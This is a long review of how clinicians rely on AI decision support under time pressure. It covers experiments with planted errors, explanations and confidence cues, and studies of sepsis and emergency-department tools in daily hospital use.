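The usual explanation is anchoring. People start from the first answer they have and adjust it as they think, but adjusting takes effort and they tend to stop too soon. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes anchoring on AI advice as giving it too much weight relative to other evidence. For example, a doctor might initially think sepsis is as likely as not. Her examination favors no sepsis by 3 to 1, and the software's warning favors sepsis by 2 to 1. Together, these make the odds 3 to 2 against sepsis. If she in effect counts the warning twice, the odds become 4 to 3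 in favor, and she reaches the wrong conclusion.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people anchor less on an AI's prediction when they have more time. They showed online workers an AI's prediction of a student's performance and varied how long the workers had to make their own. With more time, people moved further from wrong predictions. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people extra time when the AI was less confident and told them how confident it was. This helped people reject wrong low-confidence predictions, but their overall accuracy was about the same as when the researchers divided the time in other ways.

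*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared AI advice given before participants' first answer with advice given after it. In the experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many imaginary aliens as they could, choosing medicines by working through a set of rules. Some saw a timer for the whole session and another for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise an inferior or wrong one. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for an inferior one that still worked, and 0 for a wrong one.

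| | Agreement with poor advice (no timers / timers) | Seconds per puzzle (no timers / timers) | Average score (no timers / timers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41% / 59% | 76 / 41 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| Own answer first, then advice | 36% / 44% | 79 / 55 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| No advice | – | 86 / 44 | 0.66 / 0.51 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before answering followed much more of its poor advice than people who answered first, but they scored nearly as well. They took 41 seconds per alien, while those who answered first took 55, so in 20 minutes they could treat about 29 aliens instead of 22. Hurried people with no advice did far worse than either group. Showing the advice first may therefore be better for a long queue if the AI's mistakes are mild, but worse if a single mistake can kill.

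People who answer before they see the advice can instead anchor on their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) in which people always answered first. Giving them less time for that first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider afterward usually made them rely on it less. In Swaroop and colleagues' own experiment, agreement with poor advice rose slightly among people who answered first, perhaps because the timers put pressure on both stages.

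A time limit can make people rely more on whichever came first, the software's advice or their own impression. Which is safer to rely on depends on whether the software is more accurate than a hurried clinician.

The trauma experiment offers weak evidence of the same pattern. Participants followed a wrong recommendation in 6 of the 12 decisions where they had not yet answered when it appeared, whereas only 2 in 31 abandoned a right answer they had already given. The undecided participants may have faced harder cases, though, so the timing may not explain the difference.

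Hospitals cannot always choose whether an AI recommendation comes before or after the clinician's own assessment. An AI system can analyze a tissue sample before the pathologist opens the image, but a trauma team and its software receive information about the patient at the same time. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an early recommendation is based on less information, while a later, more accurate one may come after the team has committed to a plan.

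### Conflicting results on reliance

Experiments outside medicine disagree about whether time limits increase reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) as evidence that time limits do. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) also reported that people with less time to look for targets in a simulated drone mission depended more on an automated aid. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made results worse when the aid was unreliable.

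Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that people with less time did not depend more on an automated aid. They gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per image to search X-rays of bags for guns and knives. For half of the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a weapon. People with 5 seconds found 84% of the weapons, compared with 94% for people with 10 seconds.

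Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The earlier experiments put people under much more time pressure. Even with the 5-second limit, participants in the luggage experiment took only 2.5 seconds on average to respond when a bag contained a weapon, so they may not have felt much need for help. The task was also fairly easy, and people were more accurate without the aid than with it, so relying on it more would have been a mistake.

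Both sets of results could fit the theory that people rely on a system when it is likely to do better than they would in the time available. But in Rice and colleagues' experiment, people depended more on an unreliable aid under pressure, which they should not have done if they had judged it well. They may not have known how poor it was, or they may have been following a simple rule to trust the machine when in a hurry. To predict what its own staff will do, a hospital would need to know how accurate they are when hurried, which tests in quiet conditions do not measure.

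Time limits can also affect how well people judge when to rely on a system. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected a system's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They made worse choices with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. More information about the system improved their choices.

Time pressure may also affect how often people consult a system. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan simulated missile strikes and increased the time pressure toward the end. Participants used the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. An emergency doctor might likewise open a diagnostic tool more often on a busy night without becoming more willing to accept its suggestions.

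People can also keep hurrying after a time limit is removed. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After a timed block, they kept up the faster pace in untimed blocks. The timers did not significantly increase agreement with poor advice. Each pathologist in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also worked both with and without the countdown in the same round. If some of them kept hurrying after the countdown was removed, the experiment would have underestimated its effect.

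### What a countdown leaves out

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in a pathology laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a timer on each one. A pathologist with forty samples can spend ten seconds on an easy one and five minutes on a hard one, or ask a colleague. A countdown on every image removes that choice, so it may exaggerate the harm that time pressure does in difficult cases. The alien puzzles were closer to a real queue because people could exceed the recommended 60 seconds and make up the time later, although the aliens did not get sicker while they waited, as hospital patients can.

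The trauma experiment also had no interruptions. Staff listened to an orderly report from start to finish, whereas the leader of a real trauma team may have to break off to answer a nurse or take a call. Interruptions had no clear effect in the prescribing experiment, but that experiment had no time limit. They may do more harm when clinicians have no time to find their place again.

Fatigue could change reliance in either direction. A tired doctor might accept whatever the system recommends, or she might not bother to look, as Yesil's report that use fell over a shift suggests. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey note in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* that little was known about how a person's state alters the effects of such aids. An online session of about half an hour cannot answer that question.

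Emergencies also cause a kind of stress that a time limit alone does not. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out well-practiced checklist steps, but they communicated less well and later remembered less about the case. If following the software became one of those practiced steps, staff might keep doing it under stress while losing track of the details they would need to notice that it was wrong.

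Finally, participants in these experiments were not held accountable for their decisions. Several of the trauma staff worried that rejecting a recommendation in real practice could damage their team's trust in them or be used against them in court. One surgical resident thought they might be more afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency, assuming its developers had trained it to the best standard. A senior surgeon trusted colleagues more than the AI because their training was familiar. Doctors remain legally responsible whether or not they follow the AI. If the patient's record shows that a doctor rejected the software's recommendation to transfuse, she may have to defend that choice months later to people who have much more time to think about it than she did.

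## Experiments with wrong advice, explanations and warnings

Clinicians can follow wrong advice even without time pressure. Researchers have planted errors in systems' output to measure how often clinicians notice them. Some have also added information that might help, such as an explanation of the recommendation or a warning that it may be unreliable. Such information improves reliance only if it leads clinicians to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

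### Two earlier results that seem to conflict

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. In most cases they also saw an AI model's predictions. About half of the participants saw the predictions with an explanation, a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers deliberately biased some of the predictions, for example by using a model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

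Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' diagnostic judgments were correct. The table shows how far the predictions moved that figure.

| Predictions | Change without heat maps (percentage points) | Change with heat maps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps reduced the harm from biased predictions by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect. They could in principle have exposed the bias by highlighting areas outside the lungs, which should not affect a prediction of pneumonia. But a heat map shows only which areas influenced the model's prediction, and the clinician has to judge whether those areas are medically relevant.

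Based on these figures, the AI without heat maps would lower accuracy overall if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased, because a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as an ordinary one raised it. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. Both estimates are very uncertain.

Experiments in intensive care seem more encouraging. In *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (2023), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward and gave them AI treatment recommendations, some of them unsafe. Most doctors promptly rejected the unsafe ones, and many asked for a senior colleague's help. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations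 than to safe ones, but they did not look noticeably more at any of the four kinds of explanation shown beside the unsafe ones. The explanations therefore do not seem to have alerted the doctors.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. Jabbour and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy, from 73.0% to 61.7%. If the biased predictions corrected no mistakes, about 85% of the judgments that would have been correct stayed correct, so this result could also be described as most doctors rejecting the advice.

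The errors probably also differed in how obvious they were. Intensive-care doctors adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs every day and can recognize a dangerous dose without looking it up, but a wrong prediction of pneumonia in a breathless 85-year-old is still plausible. Jabbour and colleagues' participants also had to interpret chest X-rays, which in many hospitals a radiologist would do for them.

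Access to colleagues may also account for some of the difference, since doctors in the simulated ward could ask for a second opinion, whereas the survey participants answered alone. But an experimenter playing the bedside nurse influenced a few of the intensive-care doctors to accept unsafe recommendations. In the eye-tracking experiment, the doctors had also chosen a treatment before they saw the AI's recommendation, so they could compare it with their own judgment. No experiment has varied all these conditions separately, and it is unclear which matters most.

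### Planted errors in a chatbot's answers

A language model's answer usually comes with fluently written reasons, whether it is right or wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects doctors from a model's mistakes. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

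Three reviewers, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored each doctor's reasoning. They looked at the diagnoses the doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps the doctor proposed.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
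| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The loss on the cases with errors was probably larger than these averages. If the scores cover all six cases and the whole 14-point loss came from the three with errors, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those three. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those doctors, they would have lost about 40 points on each faulty case.

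Some of that gap may exist because the first group received good advice, which probably raised their scores above what they would have achieved alone. Because every doctor was offered ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether a tool that is wrong half the time is worse than no tool. It also cannot show whether the course helped, since all the doctors had taken it.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to estimate what doctors would have decided without the wrong advice. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, choosing questions and examinations as they would in a clinic. An AI assistant followed each conversation and proposed diagnoses. The doctor could see these suggestions in some consultations, and in the rest the system recorded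 them but kept them hidden.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. The second group must have reached the same mistake from the same conversation. Someone who counted only agreements would attribute all 55.8% to the software, but at most about 17 percentage points seem to be due to seeing the suggestion. Even that difference could be chance, since the adjusted odds ratio was 2.08 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 5.19.

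The assistant also helped doctors reach the right diagnosis. They included it among their answers, of which they could give up to three, in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't. Consultations with the suggestions took about 11% longer. However, the researchers chose difficult cases and barred doctors from using their usual reference sources, which may have made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a clinic. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

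### Experience and plausible falsehoods

Experience in the task seems to protect clinicians from wrong advice better than any measure tested so far, though not completely. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results by level of experience.

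| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would have missed the difference. These figures include no ratings made without a suggestion, so they combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, as Qazi and colleagues' figures did.

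In *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had 41 doctors interpret brain scans with help from a language model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to propose an invented disease, "neurocadmiumatosis", as the most likely diagnosis. Yamashita (2026), in a report for the Japanese outlet ITmedia, writes that 18 of the 26 doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology put it on their own lists of possible diagnoses, and none of the 15 with more training did.

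Most of the doctors who listed the disease did not rely on it heavily. Fifteen of the 18 still put the correct diagnosis first and ranked the invented one second or third. Their median confidence in it was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The model raised accuracy across all 41 doctors from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease improved about as much as those who rejected it. A researcher who scored only the first diagnosis would have found an improvement and missed the false entry. In a hospital, that entry might still lead to an unnecessary test or take up a colleague's time.

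The more experienced doctors may have known the field well enough to distrust a suggested disease they had never heard of. That knowledge would not protect them from accepting a wrong suggestion that named a real disease. In the mammogram experiment, even the very experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

False medical findings can be even harder to recognize, because no doctor knows the whole literature. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, summarizes a survey published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts were accurate, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on the claims in 31 of 40 readings of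 accurate abstracts and 23 of 40 readings of false ones.

Doctors were therefore only 1.35 times as likely to be willing to act on a true abstract as on a false one, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.98 to 1.85, is consistent with no difference. They also gave true and false abstracts similar ratings for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They rated the abstracts they would act on as more accurate, more precise and better structured, and Yesil concludes that persuasiveness drove their decisions. It may have, but a doctor who already believes a claim will rate it as accurate, so the ratings don't show what convinced the doctor.

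The survey is a hard test in one respect, because a reader can rarely detect a well-made falsehood from an abstract alone. A doctor would need to find the original study. The survey asked what doctors would do and involved no patients, so some might have looked further before treating anyone. However, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, in practice, some AI errors got past human review into the papers that emergency patients received.

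### A traffic light for doubtful answers

If clinicians can't recognize a wrong answer by reading it, a separate signal might help them decide which answers to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal with 72 doctors who had training in AI. Each doctor evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

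Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to give them a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a numerical rating of the accuracy of the recommendation for that case, shown with a red, amber or green traffic light. Three language models from different families rated each recommendation, and the doctors saw the average.

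Doctors who received the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The earlier trial, in which doctors lost 14 points, used a different version of ChatGPT and made a different comparison, so the two results can't be combined to estimate how much of that harm the cues would undo.

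The trial measured only the combined effect of the two cues. Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial describes them as a single intervention, and no group received just one. The traffic light may have produced the whole benefit, or the benchmark figure may have made doctors take the light more seriously. One cue could even have done harm that the other outweighed. To separate their effects, the researchers would need four groups: one with neither cue, one with only the traffic light, one with only the benchmark figure, and one with both.

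The combined score also doesn't show separately how the cues affected responses to right and wrong advice. If the cues had no effect on scores for the three sound recommendations, doctors' scores on the three faulty ones must have risen by about 15 points. The rise must have been larger if an unhelpful amber light made some doctors doubt a sound recommendation.

It is also unclear whether the cues made doctors think more carefully. A red light means that the outputs of three other models conflict with ChatGPT's answer, so the light is itself AI advice. A doctor could improve her score simply by trusting the light over ChatGPT. That might still help patients, but she would then be relying on a different system, whose mistakes she is no better able to notice.

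Those mistakes may be more common outside an experiment. A researcher who inserts a wrong diagnosis into a good answer creates an error that other models, given the same case, would probably not make. ChatGPT's own mistakes may be harder for them to detect. For example, if a patient's heart failure looks like pneumonia, several models trained on similar text might all choose pneumonia, and the light would be green. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how often this happens.

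### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, argue that doctors should see how well a system has performed on past cases similar to their current patient's. They base this on an experiment with 272 participants, which they say compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. They report that showing overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing accuracy on similar past cases did.

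The participants were adults in the United States recruited from an online research pool, not clinicians, according to the original report of the experiment, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). They read a few facts about a person in California, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this task partly because it needs no expert knowledge.

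One of the five groups had no AI, and another saw only the AI's answers. The other three also received information about the AI's performance. The third group was told that the AI was right 80% of the time, the fourth saw its confidence in each answer, and the fifth saw its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. The researchers calculated accuracy for similar people by sorting past cases into sets with shared characteristics and counting how often the AI had been right in each.

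| Information shown | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer alone | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, and slightly better than the AI by itself, which was right 80% of the time. However, the researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so that comparison was not fully randomized. The more useful comparison is with people who saw only the AI's answer. Showing accuracy for similar people added 2.5 points, or one more correct judgment in 40. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so it could easily be chance. Confidence scores did at least as well, although the later article's title suggests going beyond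 them.

The later article also says that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's wrong answers so that the signals were appropriately low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with seeing its answer alone. A figure above 1 means they were more likely to follow it.

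| Information added | AI right | AI wrong, signal low | AI wrong, signal high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 (may be chance) | 1.3 (may be chance) |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

If 70% of people would have followed a wrong answer shown on its own, about 56% would follow it when it came with a low accuracy figure for similar people, and about 81% would when the figure was high. A high figure therefore made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Showing the accuracy figure may have done less harm than showing a confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

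People responded sensibly to both signals, accepting more answers when the figure was high and fewer when it was low. The outcome depended on whether the figure was informative for that case. A hospital that wants to display a similar figure would therefore have to test it as carefully as the advice, and in particular count how often it is high when the advice is wrong.

In clinical cases, there may be few similar patients, and someone has to decide which patients count as similar. A sepsis system might have a good record for patients in their seventies with a fever but a poor one for patients the same age who have just had surgery. For a woman in both groups, the reported accuracy could depend on which group was used.

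Participants in the income experiment also learned after every judgment, including ten practice ones, whether they had been right. A nurse who assigns triage levels seldom gets such feedback. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how much to rely on a system through exposure to it rather than through explanation, because participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI. But every group received the same feedback, so the experiment did not test whether exposure improved their decisions.

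### Reasons and first judgments

Explanations of an answer have a weaker record than signals of its reliability. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps added 1.5 percentage points to accuracy when predictions were ordinary and 2.3 when they were biased, so they did not simply make people accept more predictions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found that AI recommendations strongly influenced the doses that 86 intensive-care doctors chose, but adding a simple explanation did not increase the influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanation were unrelated to whether it changed their decisions, so when clinicians ask for explanations in surveys, it may not mean that explanations would change what they do.

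Outside medicine, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on visual reasoning puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and with an AI's answer they solved 53.5% to 60.5%. Adding explanations, heat maps or the AI's stated probabilities did not clearly improve on the answer alone. In every condition, people agreed with correct answers far more often than they corrected wrong ones.

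Confidence scores helped more in the income experiment, perhaps because people there were right 78% of the time without help. When a low score made them doubt the AI, they could rely on their own reasonable judgment. Someone who can solve only a quarter of the puzzles gains little from learning that an answer is doubtful. The same could be true of a junior doctor who sees a red light beside a diagnosis and has no better idea. She would also need someone to ask. Explanations have a related limit. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that they rarely help unless they let people verify the answer.

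Hospitals could also make clinicians answer before they see the advice, though the experiments with time limits suggest this has a drawback as well as a benefit. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien-treatment experiment, people who answered first followed less of the poor advice. But in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, trauma staff who first answered wrongly usually kept their answer even after correct advice.

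Making a first judgment does not always keep people from following wrong advice. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged images for skin cancer, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 53% of the time and their final answers 67%. The AI was right 80% of the time, so they gained about half of what they would have gained by accepting every prediction. After they saw the prediction, their accuracy rose on every image the AI got right and fell on every image it got wrong.

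Requiring clinicians to judge a case before seeing the advice might help experienced radiologists a good deal if they would otherwise give up correct ratings, but it might hurt a department that needs less experienced staff to accept more good advice. The skin-cancer and trauma experiments can't be used to measure this tradeoff, because all participants answered, or had the chance to answer, before they saw the advice.

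Training remains the least tested remedy. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used a chatbot. This practice could give students the feedback that clinical work often lacks, particularly if they learn afterward which answers were wrong. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare how trained and untrained students respond to the same mix of right and wrong advice, preferably some months after the training.

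### Time limits and the frequency of errors

Few of these tests put participants under time pressure. Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial allowed both groups an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than a triage nurse has. The trauma and alien-treatment experiments also had time limits. The reports of the income experiment, the family-doctor consultations and the 2026 traffic-light trial don't mention a time limit, and neither does Yesil's account of the abstracts survey.

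Time pressure would probably affect each kind of information differently. A doctor can take in a traffic light at a glance but needs time to interpret a heat map or read a written reason. But a hurried doctor might stop checking after seeing a green light, which would make a misleading green more dangerous. A trial could test this by giving doctors the same cases with and without the light, at two speeds, and counting their responses to right and wrong advice separately. The nearest evidence is the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, in which more information about the system improved hurried choices.

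Planted errors were also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. Half of the recommendations were wrong for some doctors in the 2025 trial and for all doctors in the 2026 trial, and 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Doctors who see several bad answers in an hour may become suspicious and check more. If so, the experiments underestimate how often clinicians would follow a wrong recommendation from a system that had been right for the previous two hundred patients. Testing this directly would require each participant to judge hundreds of cases with only a few errors among them, which few clinicians have time to do.

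## Studies of systems in daily hospital use

In most experiments, researchers show participants the advice. Hospital staff often have to decide whether to look at it, and they do so between seeing patients, during long shifts. Studies of systems in daily use can record those decisions.

### A diagnostic assistant that doctors stopped opening

A 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a language-model tool, followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department. Doctors in one unit could use the tool, while doctors in the other worked as usual. According to Yesil, expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Doctors' use of the tool still fell from 68% to 30% over the study period.

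The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell over a shift, by 28% with each additional hour (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% four hours later (13% to 32% across the confidence interval).

Yesil attributes the decline to exhaustion. That could explain the fall within a shift, but it doesn't easily explain a decline over four weeks, because doctors begin each shift more or less rested. They may have tried the tool out of curiosity and found that its suggestions, even when appropriate, rarely included anything they hadn't thought of. Fatigue is also only one possible explanation for the fall within a shift. The department may fill up as the day goes on, and a doctor near the end of her shift may spend more of her time on patients she has already assessed.

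The pathologists in the countdown experiment relied on AI slightly more when they were hurried, but its estimate was already on their screens. Opening SHAKED took effort, and according to the theory of checking, that effort becomes harder to spare as the pressure rises.

Doctors abandoned the tool unevenly. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63). Yesil interprets this as a sensible choice to use the tool for complex decisions, where it helps most. That may be right, but to confirm it, the researchers would need to show that the tool's suggestions were more useful for those patients than for others.

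Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.077). By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with consultations being anywhere from 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer.

Comparing whole units avoids the bias that would arise if doctors opened the tool mainly for difficult patients, which would make it look harmful in a comparison of patients with and without it. But comparing units also makes any benefit look smaller. If the tool saves 20 minutes each time doctors open it, and they open it for half of their patients, the unit's average falls by only 10 minutes. With only one unit on each side, any lasting difference between the two, such as a more experienced senior doctor or a closer scanner, also affects the result. Following more patients in the same two units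 would not remove that effect.

The developers had reported much larger benefits a few months earlier. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) places Shaked at Rambam Health Care Campus, so it is probably the same tool as the Rambam system in the trial record. The developers said it had shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Their figures cover six months, whereas the study covered four weeks and may have used different measures. Still, the study's comparison of lengths of stay does not support an expectation of saving an hour.

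Clinicians have kept using some language-model tools for longer. Yuksel describes an assistant built into the record system of a European university hospital. In a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, 64% used it daily. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it over five months, and more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly. That averages fewer than three conversations per user per month, which means many users can't have used it much.

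The two tools also serve different purposes. More than 70% of the interactions in the pilot were requests to summarize records, find information or draft notes. The assistant takes over part of the work doctors already have to do, whereas a list of possible diagnoses gives them more to read. The usage figures aren't directly comparable either, since a weekly user might consult the assistant about one patient in fifty.

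### Sepsis warnings that doctors answered

TREWS, the sepsis system introduced earlier, is the best-known example of a system whose warnings doctors answered. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers five Johns Hopkins hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. The system screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Doctors and other prescribers eventually entered a judgment on 89% of the flagged patients, and on 73% within three hours. With earlier systems, staff typically responded to 6% to 45% of alerts, or the hospital had to employ people to review them.

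The alert appeared as an icon in the clinician's list of patients, and she could keep working without answering it. Nurses could examine an alert first and pass it on if they saw signs of a new or worsening infection. Before switching the system on, the developers set a separate alert threshold for each hospital and recruited local clinicians to promote the system. Afterward they sent weekly emails on how each unit was responding.

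Henry and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with answering an alert within three hours. This analysis covered 3,775 patients with sepsis who had not yet been prescribed antibiotics. Emergency department staff were 1.22 times as likely as ward staff to answer in time, and people who had recently answered another alert were also more likely to do so. Staff were less likely to respond after a day with many alerts on their unit, which is consistent with alert fatigue. The number of new admissions made no clear difference.

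The effect of recent experience has at least two explanations. Answering an alert may teach people that the system is useful or easy to operate. Or some people may be inclined to answer alerts and would have answered both the earlier and the later one without learning anything.

Doctors also dismissed 712 of 2,463 alerts (29%) for patients who had sepsis and went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics. Dismissals were more common on evening and night shifts, and when the patient lacked typical symptoms, was younger, or was severely ill in other ways. Henry and colleagues suggest that when the workload is high, dismissing an alert may seem quicker than evaluating it. The higher dismissal rate for patients without typical symptoms is more troubling, because a warning is most useful when the illness isn't obvious.

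Every hospital in the study displayed the factors behind each alert, so the study cannot show how many alerts doctors would have answered without that display. The experiments on explanations give little reason to expect a large effect. Many readers still credited transparency for the system's success. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* quotes an adviser to the American Medical Association who pointed to the display, but Henry and colleagues say only that this context may have helped.

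Johns Hopkins University and two of the researchers, Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, also had a financial stake in the result, because they are entitled to revenue from a license to Bayesian Health, a company that Saria founded and that she and the university partly own. This is a good reason to want independent tests of the claims about patients' health, though it doesn't make the response rate wrong, since that figure comes from the system's own logs.

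### Why a fast answer does not prove benefit

When a doctor confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time from the alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) than when the doctor dismissed it, answered later or never answered. Both groups received alerts, so this difference does not measure how much time the alert itself saved.

The same gap could appear even if the alert had no effect. In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients have obvious sepsis and receive antibiotics after one hour. The other 50 have subtle sepsis and receive them after four hours. These times are the same with or without an alert. Doctors answer most alerts about the obvious cases quickly and most alerts about the subtle cases slowly.

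| | Alert answered fast | Alert answered slowly or never |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis, antibiotics after 1 hour | 40 patients | 10 patients |
| Subtle sepsis, antibiotics after 4 hours | 10 patients | 40 patients |
| Average time to antibiotics | 1.6 hours | 3.4 hours |

Patients whose alerts received a fast answer got antibiotics 1.8 hours sooner on average, entirely because they were easier to diagnose.

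Henry and colleagues adjusted for age, symptoms, severity, other illnesses and several features of the unit and the doctor. That removes part of the problem, but records don't capture everything a doctor notices at the bedside. The choice of comparison group also explains part of the gap. Doctors who confirmed an alert had judged that the patient had sepsis, while the comparison group included patients whose doctors had ruled it out and were therefore unlikely to order antibiotics for it. When the researchers compared patients whose alerts were confirmed or dismissed within three hours with all the others, the difference shrank to 1.12 hours.

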